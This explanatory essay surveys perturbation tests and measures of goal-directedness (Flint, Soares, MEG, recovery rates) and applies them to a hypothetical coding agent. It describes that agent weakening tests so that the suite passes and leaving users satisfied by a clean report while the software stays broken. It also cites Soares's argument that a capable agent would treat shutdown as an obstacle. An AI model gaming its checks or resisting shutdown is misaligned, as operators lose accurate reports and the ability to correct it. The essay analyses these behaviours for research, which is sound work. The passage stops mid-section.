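# How verdicts of goal-directedness depend on the observer's choices

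## What is the perturbation test for goal-directedness?

A system is goal-directed, in the everyday sense, if its behaviour aims at some outcome. People say this of a dog on its way to the water bowl, a guided missile and now AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The perturbation test lets an observer check for goal-directedness from outside. The observer picks an end state, disturbs (or "perturbs") the system while it is running, and watches whether it reaches that state anyway. The more perturbations the system overcomes, and the bigger they are, the more goal-directed it is with respect to that end state.

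The test does not depend on thoughts, plans or feelings. The approach comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals that began in the 1940s. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow counted behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and gave a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a purposeful machine.

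### Flint's optimizing systems

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed a modern version of the perturbation test in 2020. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of configurations (the target set) from any starting point in a larger set (the basin of attraction), even if disturbed along the way. For a ball in a valley, the bottom is the target and the whole valley is the basin.

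In Flint's account, a system is more robust the more ways it can be pushed, and the harder it can be pushed, without changing where it ends up. A self-driving car may still reach its destination if someone moves it to another spot on the road, but fail completely if someone alters a few critical bits in its computer's memory. Robustness, and therefore optimization, is a matter of degree.

Flint uses this criterion to define "optimization", which covers more than most people would call goal-directed. A growing tree, for example, is an optimizing system by this definition, but Flint does not consider it a goal-directed agent. Using the criterion to test for goal-directedness therefore goes further than Flint did.

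A short program that computes the square root of 2 is a good example. It starts from a guess, say *x* = 1, and lowers the quantity (*x*² − 2)², which is smallest when *x*² equals 2. At each step it computes the slope of this quantity at the current guess, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and moves the guess a little way downhill. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, the guesses run 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410, 1.413, and soon settle at 1.41421.

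Suppose someone uses a debugger (a tool for changing a program's memory while it runs) to overwrite 1.334 with 2. The slope at 2 is 16, so the next guess is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the program repeats the same numbers and reaches the same answer two steps late. Most software doesn't recover like this. If someone overwrites a variable that a web server is using to answer a request, the server will probably crash or send back rubbish.

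The basin of starting points from which the program finds the root is smaller than Flint suggests. Flint includes every number that the computer can represent, but with the formula above, some of them fail. An estimate of −1 converges to −1.41421, because (*x*² − 2)² is equally small there. An estimate of 0 stays at 0, where the slope is zero. An estimate of 10 jumps to −186 at the next step and then grows without limit. (Smaller steps would fix the failure at 10, but not the one at −1.) The example still works, but how robust the program looks depends on which numbers somebody thinks of writing into it.

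For contrast, Flint describes a billiard table with the balls in motion. The balls always come to rest in some arrangement, but if someone shifts one of them a few inches while they are still moving, they will very likely come to rest in a different arrangement, and nothing will bring them back to the first. The table fails the test because it has no small set of end states that it reaches regardless of interference. A satellite also fails, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

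### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, gives a looser version of the test for AI. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting setups and despite many kinds of obstacles. People wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start talking about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it. A chess program shows a little of the same thing if it reliably reaches checkmate no matter how its opponent moves.

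The two definitions match closely. Soares's starting setups correspond to Flint's basin, the obstacles to perturbations, and the outcome to the target set. But Flint ascribes the property to a whole closed system, which includes both the robot and the object it is moving. Soares ascribes wanting to the AI alone, and so has to separate the AI from its surroundings.

Soares wrote the piece to explain why AI in late 2023 was poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and also did not seem to want very much. Soares argued that these were more or less the same fact. A long task in a complicated world brings surprises that nobody can plan for, so a system can finish it only by repeatedly turning back towards its target. If this is right, AI that gets better at long tasks will also get harder to deflect. Soares adds that the target need not be the one that the developers trained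 for or the user asked for, and that such a system would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

The weakness that Soares started from has since largely gone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the agent succeeds with a given reliability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about half of the software tasks that take a person around five hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the task length at the same success rate was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks of that length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November in *AI R&D-relevant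 model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update shows recent models finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, although they still fall short of people where the work calls for judgment.

These measure task length, and a long time horizon does not prove that an agent would recover from deliberate interference. Still, a week of software work contains plenty of accidental interference. Packages fail to install, a fix in one place breaks something in another, and an error message is misleading. An agent that regularly gets through such problems has passed an informal perturbation test, though nobody has recorded which perturbations it met. Some researchers now run formal tests. For instance, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026)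 describes an agent that must find its way to a goal square on grids of different sizes, with controlled changes to the grid, and scores its moves relative to a candidate goal.

### A coding agent and its test suite

Suppose a coding agent's only job is to make a test suite pass. A test suite is a collection of small programs, each of which runs part of a larger program and checks the result. This one has 200 tests, and 12 of them fail. The agent's operator is the person who gives it the job and can correct or stop it. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and repeated attempts.

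The model works in a loop, reading files, editing them, running the tests, reading the errors and editing again. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a second loop around this one. When the model stops, the harness checks whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the harness sends another message or starts a fresh session, so the task continues after the model alone would have stopped.

Programmers already use arrangements like this. Zarar (2026), in *Replacing prompts with loops*, specified a script that runs a test suite and sends the failures to Claude. Claude may edit the program and the tests, but not the script. A second model, Codex, then reviews each change for up to five rounds.

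To test the agent, an observer waits until it is partway through the job and then interferes. Three perturbations will do to begin with:

- putting back the old version of a file that the agent has just repaired
- renaming a file that other files rely on
- uninstalling a package that the program needs

Suppose the agent still gets all 200 tests to pass within two hours in 95% of runs with the old file, 90% with the renamed file and 85% with the missing package. This is the same pattern as in the square-root program, with a code base in place of a single number.

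### Notation

Some notation, used here only for exposition, will make it easier to change one thing at a time. Neither Flint nor Soares uses it, and the research group Dovetail notes in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

Let *T* be the target set. Let *P* be the perturbation distribution, meaning the perturbations that the observer tries and the weight that each one gets. Let *B* be the boundary, the line that assigns each part of the situation to the system or to its environment, and let *h* be the time allowed. (This *h* is a time limit for a run and has nothing to do with METR's time horizon.) The recovery rate *R* is then the probability, over perturbations drawn from *P*, that the system inside *B* reaches *T* within time *h*. For a finite list of perturbations *p*,

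*R* = Σ *P*(*p*) × Pr(the system reaches *T* within *h*, given *p*).

With equal weights, the coding agent's recovery rate is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.90.

The verdict is positive if *R* passes a threshold and clearly exceeds the baseline, which is how often the system's surroundings would end up in *T* if the system were absent or acted at random. The baseline is needed because some targets come about by themselves. Zarar's tests were "flaky", meaning that they failed on one run and passed on the next with no change to the code. If all 12 failing tests in the example were flaky, the suite might well pass eventually if someone kept rerunning it, so an agent that only reran it could have a fairly high recovery rate. Suppose the suite passes within two hours in 5% of runs without the agent, and the observer has set the threshold at 80%. A recovery rate of 90% then gives a positive verdict.

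Most of these ingredients have precedents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a goal as a set of goal states and a condition on when the agent must reach them, which amounts to *T* and a version of *h*. Mathematicians who study stability use something very close to *R*. *How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (Lundström, 2017) estimates the probability that a system returns from a random perturbation within a time τ, and counts it as returned once it enters a small neighbourhood that the tester defined beforehand.

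To estimate basin stability, which is the recovery rate *R* with no time limit, *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) draws *N* perturbed starting states at random, simulates each one until it is clear whether it returns, and divides the number that return, *M*, by *N*. The standard error from sampling is √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*N*), however many variables the system has. At a recovery rate of 90%, a hundred runs give a standard error of 3 percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to push the estimate below a threshold of 80%.

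The observer has to settle six things before any of this counting can begin.

| What the observer supplies | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Boundary *B* | The model and the harness are the system; all else, operator included, is environment |
| Target set *T* | All 200 tests pass |
| Perturbation distribution *P* | Old file, renamed file, missing package, one third each |
| Time *h* | Two hours |
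| Threshold | 80% |
| Description of states | The text of every file and the result of every test |

An observer can only name a target in terms of what their description of the system records. If the description records only whether the test suite passes, a repaired program looks the same as one whose failing tests were deleted. A description can also include too much. Adding a thousand dummy variables that the system resets to zero at every step makes the basin of attraction enormous without making the system better at anything.

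All these choices make up the observer's frame, and a verdict holds relative to a frame. Without any change to the coding agent, raising the threshold to 95% makes it fail, and cutting *h* to ten minutes may make it fail badly, only because it is still working then.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that a verdict of goal-directedness depends on parameters is different from the claims that the parameters are arbitrary and that the verdict is a matter of opinion. Concluding that a system is goal-directed whenever somebody chooses to say so conflates all three.

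The square-root program shows how much the result can depend on the parameters. Let the target be 1.41421 and let the program run for as long as it needs. If the observer overwrites the estimate with numbers drawn evenly from between 0 and 2, the recovery rate is 100%. If the numbers come from between −2 and 2, the rate is 50%, because negative estimates converge to −1.41421. Adding −1.41421 to the target set brings the rate back to 100%. Stability researchers accept this kind of dependence. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) states that basin stability depends on a class of perturbations that someone has to choose in advance.

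The choice of parameters is often not arbitrary, because there is often a reason to prefer one choice to another. Lundström recommends perturbations that reflect what the system may meet in reality. Schultz and colleagues use the distribution to encode what is known about which perturbations are likely. By that standard, an observer of the coding agent should give more weight to a colleague restoring an old file, which happens often, than to a fire in the data centre. But some choices are hard to justify, such as setting a threshold at 80% rather than 75%.

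Nothing so far makes a verdict a matter of opinion, which would mean that two people could use the same frame and disagree about the result without either being mistaken. Once the frame is fixed, the number of recoveries is a count. If the records show 90 recoveries in 100 runs, someone who gets 60 has miscounted. This would be true even if the frame were wholly arbitrary, just as a person's height in feet is a matter of fact even though the length of a foot is a historical accident.

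*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more serious worry, that the verdict on a simulated mouse depends on the observer's ontology, meaning the kinds of things the observer takes to exist. In the notation above, this worry concerns the description of states, and it has force if people cannot agree on a description or give reasons for one. Many disagreements are much shallower. For example, two engineers may disagree about whether the coding agent is goal-directed because one counted after ten minutes and the other after two hours, though both counted correctly.

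## Which end state counts as the target?

Flint's billiard table fails the perturbation test if the target is one particular arrangement of the balls, but passes easily if the target is "every ball at rest". An observer can shift a ball, spin it or send it into another one, and friction still brings everything to a halt. This target is also a vanishingly small share of all the combinations of position and speed that the balls could have, because it includes only those with every speed at exactly zero.

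One reader of Flint's essay did the same thing to the satellite. The satellite fails for the target "back in the old orbit". But a satellite in low orbit keeps losing speed to the thin air, so for the target "burnt wreckage on the ground" it recovers from most pushes, which change only the date it comes down.

### Almost any system passes for some target

Other readers added the example of a metal bar. If someone heats one end, the heat spreads until the whole bar has the same temperature, as it does from any starting pattern of hot and cold that doesn't vaporize the metal. The bar is even sturdier than an AI agent in one respect, because it still conducts heat after someone drills out a speck of metal, while destroying a speck of the agent's computer may stop the agent altogether.

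Another comment raises the question of whether a galaxy with a big black hole in the middle is optimizing for having one, and credits the example to the AI researcher Ramana Kumar. If the target is a hole above a certain mass, moving a few stars around makes little difference to whether the galaxy reaches it, because the hole gains mass whenever something falls in and loses practically none.

An observer can also get a 100% recovery rate from nearly any system by running it 100 times and calling the 100 end states the target set. This works by construction, even for the billiard table and exact arrangements of balls. Requiring observers to name the target before the runs would prevent this, since a new run of the table would almost certainly not end in any of the 100 arrangements. It wouldn't exclude the metal bar, because anyone could write down its target in advance.

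So a test meant to separate coding agents from metal bars needs a way to rule out some targets. The usual proposals are to require a target set much smaller than the basin, to compare with a baseline, and to accept only targets that people find natural.

### A small target in a large basin

The best-known test case for the size requirement is a bottle cap. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan pointed out that water is much more likely to stay in a bottle with a cap than in one without, but that it is silly to call the cap an optimizer. The cap is a rigid object that somebody designed for a purpose.

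Flint replied that the cap fails the definition of an optimizing system because the target and the basin are the same set of states, those in which all the water is inside the bottle. The system therefore doesn't move from a larger set of states into a smaller one. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

This works for the target that Filan had in mind, but the sizes of the sets have little to do with the verdict. Another reader pointed out that an observer could just as well propose a basin that includes water outside the bottle. An ordinary cap would then fail because the water doesn't return, and an imaginary cap that let molecules in but not out would pass. (A passive cap like that would violate the second law of thermodynamics, so a real one would need a power supply.) The ordinary cap passes if the target is its own shape, because it springs back after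 a slight squeeze.

The requirement also excludes some things that people would call goals. For example, a robot's only aim might be to keep a chess set in its current position for as long as possible, and it stops trying once anybody moves a piece. It might fight off intruders with great ingenuity, but if the observer's description covers only the board, the basin is the same as the target, as with the cap.

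A deeper problem is that calling the target "smaller" requires a way of counting states. Suppose a metal bar holds 100 labelled packets of heat, each in the left or right half, and call the bar even if between 40 and 60 packets are on the left. If an observer counts by the number on the left, which runs from 0 to 100, then 21 of the 101 possibilities, about a fifth, are even. If the observer instead counts the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements of individual packets, about 96% are even. A real bar has so many particles that practically every arrangement is even, so by this second count the target is almost as big as the basin and the bar fails.

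In *The ground of optimization*, Flint considers whether the whole universe is optimizing for disorder, and concludes that it is at best an extremely weak optimizing system because nearly all configurations of matter are already close to maximum disorder. Counting configurations in the same way, the metal bar would also be at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

But it would rule out everything else too. In classical mechanics, a set of possible states of a closed system keeps the same volume as the system evolves (this is Liouville's theorem). If every state in the basin leads into the target by a given time, the target must be at least as large as the basin. This applies even to Flint's example of builders putting up a house in a sealed chamber, where the heat they give off makes up for the order in the walls. For the builders to qualify, an observer has to use a coarser description,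 such as where the bricks are, but with a description that coarse the metal bar qualifies again too.

The choice of target matters all the more because the definition depends almost entirely on the basin and the target. According to a review of *The ground of optimization*, the phrase about continuing "despite perturbations" is redundant, since a perturbation that leaves the system inside the basin can't stop it from reaching the target.

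### Variables that do nothing

The choice of description can inflate a score without limit. Suppose an observer measures optimization in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of states in the basin to states in the target set. A system that goes from any of 1,024 states to a single one scores log₂(1,024/1) = 10 bits.

Now add *k* binary variables to the description, each of which the system resets to zero at every step. The basin has 2ᵏ times as many states as before, because each new variable can start at 0 or 1. The target set is no larger, because all the new variables end at 0. So the score becomes

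log₂(2ᵏ × 1,024 / 1) = 10 + *k* bits.

Twenty such variables take the system from 10 bits to 30.

This also happens with real variables. Computers routinely clear memory, and wiping one 4-kilobyte page takes it from any of 2³²⁷⁶⁸ states to one. That is 32,768 bits of optimization from an operation that needs no intelligence. If an observer includes the coding agent's temporary files in the description, the clean-up routine may contribute more bits than the repairs do.

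The recovery rate doesn't have this weakness. If the observer scrambles the 20 extra variables along with everything else, the system resets them and reaches the target as often as before, so a 90% rate stays at 90%. The observer could still raise the rate by adding separate perturbations that touch only those variables, since the system would survive each one, but that is a choice about how to weight perturbations. For measures in bits, the obvious fix is to require the simplest adequate description. The reader who raised the objection suggested this but doubted it would be enough, because observers with different ideas of simplicity might still get very different scores.

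### Comparison with a baseline

A baseline helps identify an agent that merely reruns flaky tests, but it works less well on the examples above. Filan used the bottle cap, an example from the AI researcher Abram Demski, as an objection to definitions that rely on such a comparison. Much more water escapes if the cap is removed or has a hole in it, so the cap easily beats its baseline.

A human liver also passes the test if the target is a large bank balance, because without a working liver its owner would be dead or too ill to earn money. Filan finds it wrong to say that the liver is optimizing its owner's income, which seems right, but under the comparison with absence, a part counts as optimizing for everything that depends on it. The black hole passes too if the target is a galaxy with a big black hole in the middle, since the galaxy wouldn't be in that state without it.

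For the metal bar, the result depends on what replaces it. If the baseline is the same atoms in a scrambled arrangement, they still form a lump of metal whose temperature evens out, so the original bar does no better. If the baseline is a bar of the same shape made of an excellent insulator, the metal bar's temperature evens out much more within any short time limit.

The comparison can also miss real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrows a thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility, in which a person freely does something that a hidden device would otherwise have forced them to do. Filan imagines playing a good game of Go and thinking hard about each move. Unknown to Filan, the Go master Shin Jinseo is ready to take over if Filan starts playing terribly or drops dead. Removing Filan would make a win more likely,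 so by the baseline comparison, Filan isn't trying to win and might even be trying to lose.

Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer here, at least against a weaker opponent, because Filan would keep steering towards a win from many positions. The problem comes from comparing the result with what would happen if the agent were absent. The coding agent would have the same problem if a second agent stood by to finish the job whenever the first one stopped. The baseline might rise from 5% to 95%, and the first agent, at 90%, would seem to contribute nothing, although it was doing the same work as before.

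A reply to Filan says that the target is wrong. If Filan wanted only that side to win, then failing to call on Shin was a mistake, and a better description of the goal is "winning by myself" or "having fun". Changing the goal saves the comparison, but the reply concedes that somebody could keep adjusting the goal until everyone is optimizing for doing exactly what they do. It proposes to allow only simple goals.

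The same reply describes a case where judging by the outcome identifies the wrong target. Alice has lived all her life in a room with one button, and people have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when in fact it destroys them. Alice loves paintings and presses the button regularly. An observer who judges by results would conclude that her goal is to destroy paintings. The baseline comparison would lead to the same conclusion, since far fewer paintings would be destroyed without her. To identify her goal correctly, the observer has to consider what the button would do in most situations where she had similar evidence.

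### Targets that seem natural

One reader thought that the deciding factor in practice is whether the proposed target set feels like a natural class to the observer, which depends on what the observer has seen before. This explains why nobody finds a list of 100 arrangements of billiard balls convincing as a target. It doesn't help with the metal bar, though, because "the same temperature throughout" is about as natural as a target can be, and "a big black hole in the middle" is almost as natural.

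Considering only natural targets may also exclude the wrong things. An agent that has learned to exploit a quirk in a scoring program could be aiming very persistently at files with some property that no human has a word for, and it would look aimless to the observer. This is a serious problem if the purpose of the test is to catch AI systems with goals that nobody intended.

None of these filters rules out all the silly targets and keeps all the sensible ones. They only make certain easy ways of passing harder. An observer can combine them, and should also say which target they used, because "the bar is goal-directed" sounds absurd mostly without the words "with respect to an even temperature".

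### How specific is the target?

Even among sensible targets, the observer has to choose how much to specify. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard ask what it means for a mouse to have the goal of eating cheese. They ask whether it wants this piece or any piece, whether it would run after a replacement, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it now and eat it later. A tennis player might similarly be trying to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win in under an hour.

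Rajcic and Søgaard consider two goals, one described by a list of *n* statements that must be true and the other by the same *n* statements plus one more. They think it is very hard in general for an observer to tell which goal a system is directed at without a precise definition of each. They use this difficulty in an argument that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

In the perturbation test, adding a statement to the target can never raise the recovery rate, because any state that satisfies *n* + 1 statements also satisfies the first *n*. Used alone, the recovery rate therefore favours the vaguest target, and "something happens" always gets 100%. Comparing the rate with the baseline counteracts this, because a vague target also comes about more often without the system. To find out whether the extra statement matters to the mouse, an observer can create a situation where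 reaching the vaguer goal no longer means reaching the more specific one, for instance by replacing the old cheese with a new piece.

With the coding agent, the choice of target determines the verdict. Suppose an observer goes back over 100 perturbed runs, checks each against four targets, and gets these (invented) figures.

| Target | Runs that reach it, out of 100 | Runs that reach it without the agent |
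|---|---|---|
| All 200 tests pass | 90 | 5 |
| All 200 tests pass, and nobody has weakened a test | 72 | 5 |
| The software does what the user needs | 66 | 0 |
| The user is satisfied that evening | 83 | 5 |

At a threshold of 80%, the agent is goal-directed with respect to passing tests and satisfying the user, but not with respect to producing working software. In 18 runs it got the tests to pass partly by weakening them. In a few others it didn't weaken the tests, but they didn't cover what the user needed. More users are satisfied than have working software, because 17 of them saw a clean test report and haven't run into the bugs yet.

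One observer can call this agent relentless while another says it isn't really trying to fix the software, and both can be right because they have different targets in mind. The operator most needs to know about this difference. If the agent is persistent about the test report but indifferent to the software, it will keep working on the report, and the software may stay broken.

The review of *The ground of optimization* points out another limitation of target sets. A state is either in the set or not, so a run that ends with 199 tests passing counts the same as one that ends with none. Some goals also have no natural cut-off. One reader gave the example of wanting to travel as fast as possible, where a higher speed would always be better. The review's preferred alternative is a utility function, which gives every outcome a score.

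### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that builds the baseline into the definition. They started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system to the extent that this helps predict what it does. They count a system as goal-directed with respect to a utility function if assuming that it is trying to maximize that function predicts its actions better than assuming that it acts at random.

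To make that precise, they need a prediction for every level of skill, since a clumsy agent can have a goal too. For each average utility that the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. (Randomness here means entropy, hence the name "maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG.) This gives a family of policies that runs from pure chance to perfect play and assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its skill. MEG picks the member of the family that best predicts the system's real behaviour and asks how much it improves on chance. In slightly simplified notation,

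MEG = max over *q* of E[ Σₜ ( log *q*(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ) − log(1/*n*ₜ) ) ].

Here *q* is a policy in the family, *a*ₜ is the action the system takes at step *t*, *o*ₜ is what it observes before acting, and *n*ₜ is the number of actions available to it. E is the average over the system's real behaviour, and the logarithms are natural.

Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or the right at random. The mouse smells which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it −1. For a single decision like this, the family of policies has a simple form: the probability of going towards the cheese is

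e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β expresses skill. At β = 0 the mouse flips a coin, and as β grows it nearly always gets the cheese. The best prediction of this mouse has β = log 2, which gives 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8.

The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under that prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Under a coin flip it is log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. This is little more than a quarter of the maximum for one choice between two options, which a mouse that always goes to the cheese achieves by scoring 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, because the family includes policies aimed at doing as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues mention that an observer could give such a policy's score a negative sign instead.

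Doubling all the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. The score is zero if the policy acts purely at random or if the system's actions don't affect the utility. The maximum is the sum of log *n*ₜ over all the decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores, and comparing scores across tasks requires some care.

The last property bears on two cases from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In one, the grid has no cheese, and in the other, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random wandering is then as good as any plan, so nobody can tell a mouse that is pursuing the goal from one that isn't. MEG is zero if the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available without cheese, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. It seems more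 sensible to read the zero as a lack of evidence, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret low scores in general. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on the description. If the observer's utility function also depends on how soon the mouse reaches the black hole, the mouse's choices affect its utility again.

MEG can still score the metal bar as goal-directed. Suppose the observation is which half of the bar is hotter, the "action" is whether heat flows left or right, and the utility is higher when the temperatures become more equal. Heat always flows to the colder half, so the bar scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. An observer can refuse to treat heat flow as a decision, but the formula doesn't require this. Similarly, the variables that always reset to zero don't raise the score unless the observer models each reset as a choice, in which case each one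 can add as much as 0.69.

### Widening the goal

An observer who doesn't know the utility function can compute MEG over a class of them and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but most of the top row between them is a cliff. At each step there is a 30% chance that wind also blows the agent up one square. A goal square gives +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

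The experimenters then widened the goal region from one square to four and computed the best policy for each version. "Stated goal" in the table is the reward they set. "Best-fitting goal" is the best utility function a neural network found, averaged over several runs.

| Length of goal region | MEG for the stated goal | MEG for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
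| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the stated goal falls by half or more as the goal gets wider, although it rises slightly at the last step. Every one of these policies is optimal for its stated goal, so competence doesn't explain the fall. A wider goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well at it, and doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. By contrast, a wider target can raise the recovery rate but never lower it.

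The score for the best-fitting goal hardly changes, because even with four goal squares available, the agent keeps heading for the nearest ones, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path very well. An observer who didn't know the reward would probably conclude that the agent wanted the near squares and was indifferent to the rest. That conclusion describes the agent's usual behavior well but is wrong about what it was built for, which an observer might discover by placing the agent beside one of the far goal squares.

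In the first row, the best-fitting goal scores lower than the stated one, which should be impossible if the search covers the stated goal. This happens because the search can get stuck on a goal that fits well but not best, so the scores it finds are lower bounds. The spread between runs was also largest in this row, at 2.6, compared with about 0.5 in the others.

Another experiment in the same grid replaced a fraction of the agent's moves with random ones. With one move in ten at random, the agent scored 2.4 for the stated reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting goal. With half its moves at random, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. A likely reason is that MEG models an imperfect agent as making mistakes that lose little utility more often than mistakes that lose a lot, whereas this agent's random moves were as likely to take it off the cliff as on a harmless detour. The search for the best-fitting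 goal could find another utility function under which those mistakes lost little. An observer who tested only the correct goal would therefore have measured much less goal-directedness than one who searched for the best-fitting goal.

### Which variables to look at

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on the variables the observer chooses. If the observer defines utility over the system's own actions, and the class of utility functions is rich enough, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation counts as perfectly directed at doing just that. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would tell people little. They avoid the problem by leaving actions out of the target variables, and mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative.

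A system that is strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score. The score also depends on how finely the observer divides a variable, for example into "pass" and "fail" or into the number of tests that pass. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" concludes that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a given set of variables provides, and that a system may have goals even if those variables provide no evidence of them.

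An observer can easily miss goal-directedness in an agent that follows instructions. Suppose a green light means the mouse should fetch the cheese and a red light means it should stay away. Each light comes on half the time, and the mouse always obeys. If the target is the cheese alone, the mouse scores zero, because it gets the cheese only half the time and no fixed preference about cheese predicts its moves. If the observer includes the light among the target variables, the mouse scores the full 0.69. Similarly, someone who watched the coding agent do varied jobs for a month and considered only whether tests passed might see very little goal-directedness, because on many days its instructions were about something else.

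Looking further along the chain of consequences doesn't settle the target either. Suppose a system's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate state, so that anyone who knew the intermediate state would learn nothing more about the outcome from the decisions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the system's MEG with respect to the intermediate state is then at least as high as its MEG with respect to the outcome.

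Any utility function over final outcomes can be converted into one over intermediate states by giving each intermediate state the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Every policy earns the same average utility under both functions, so they give the same predictions of behaviour. A search over goals about the intermediate state therefore includes every prediction available from goals about the outcome, and possibly some better ones, so its highest score can't be lower than that of a search over outcome goals.

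This helps an observer who can't wait, because an agent with a goal for next week will already look directed at the relevant state of the world tomorrow. But it also means that an intermediate state can look just like a final goal. If the user never opens the software and judges the coding agent only by its test report, the agent will look at least as directed at the report as at the user's satisfaction, even if its developers trained it to satisfy the user. The guarantee no longer holds once the user also tries the software, because the agent's edits can then affect the user's opinion in a way that the report doesn't capture.

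## Which perturbations count, and with what weight?

Flint compares a ball rolling in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. Both systems recover from a push. If somebody builds a barrier halfway down, the ball alone gets stuck, but a capable robot lifts it over. Flint therefore calls the system with the robot more robust.

The robot also adds new ways to fail. Flipping one bit in its memory can disable it, whereas hardly any change that small would stop an ordinary ball from rolling downhill. In an empty valley, the ball still rolls down if the robot is disabled. But it may not reach the bottom if somebody disables the robot and also builds the barrier, or if the flipped bit reverses the robot's goal, so that it carries the ball to the highest point it can find.

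So "more robust" has no meaning until somebody names the perturbations. An observer who tries only barriers will rank the system with the robot first, and one who tries only flipped bits may well rank it last. (Fragile insides aren't inevitable. One of Flint's readers pointed out that a well-built AI should keep working if a server fails or some data on a hard drive gets corrupted.)

### Kind, size, timing and frequency

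To specify a perturbation, an observer has to decide what to disturb, how much, when, and how many times. A word like "barrier" does not give all of this information.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, sort perturbations of language model agents by what they alter: the user's request, the written procedures for the job, the context from earlier work, or the descriptions of the agent's tools. In each case the experimenters can remove information, add irrelevant information or insert false information, which makes twelve kinds. They keep only perturbations that leave the task unchanged and still possible. This filter is sensible, but it means their scores don't measure what agents do when a task becomes impossible.

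The size of a perturbation is hard to define. In tests of Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, removing a tool lowered the success rate by 5.3 percentage points, while rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 21.1. Each figure comes from only 19 cases, so the difference is about one lost task versus four. A real difference is still plausible, because a missing tool is conspicuous, while a false description produces no error message to warn the agent.

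The timing of a perturbation matters because the coding agent has only two hours. If a colleague puts back an old file ten minutes in, the agent has plenty of time to repair it again, but it may not have enough if this happens ten minutes before the end. If the agent has already reported success and stopped, it won't repair the file unless the harness starts another session.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents did scientific work in several stages. Perturbing the evidence lowered task accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, and perturbing the reasoning lowered it by about 51. The perturbations differed in content as well as stage, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

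How often a perturbation occurs within a run is different from the weight it gets in *P*. If an agent has a 95% chance of recovering from each perturbation, independently of the others, it has only a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴) of recovering from all 14 perturbations in a run.

A perturbation can also persist. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 400 tasks with simulated tools and made selected tools fail. Some faults affected only the first call, while others lasted for the whole run. Some produced an error message, and others produced output that looked normal but was wrong, such as a negative number of items in stock. When the prompt warned of tool failures, the models' average recovery rates were as follows.

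| | First call only | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong output, no error message | 28% | 18% |

"Recovery" here includes giving up sensibly when a tool stays broken and no other tool can replace it, which is the case in a quarter of the tasks with lasting faults. An observer measuring persistence might count giving up in those tasks as a failure.

### How weights reverse a ranking

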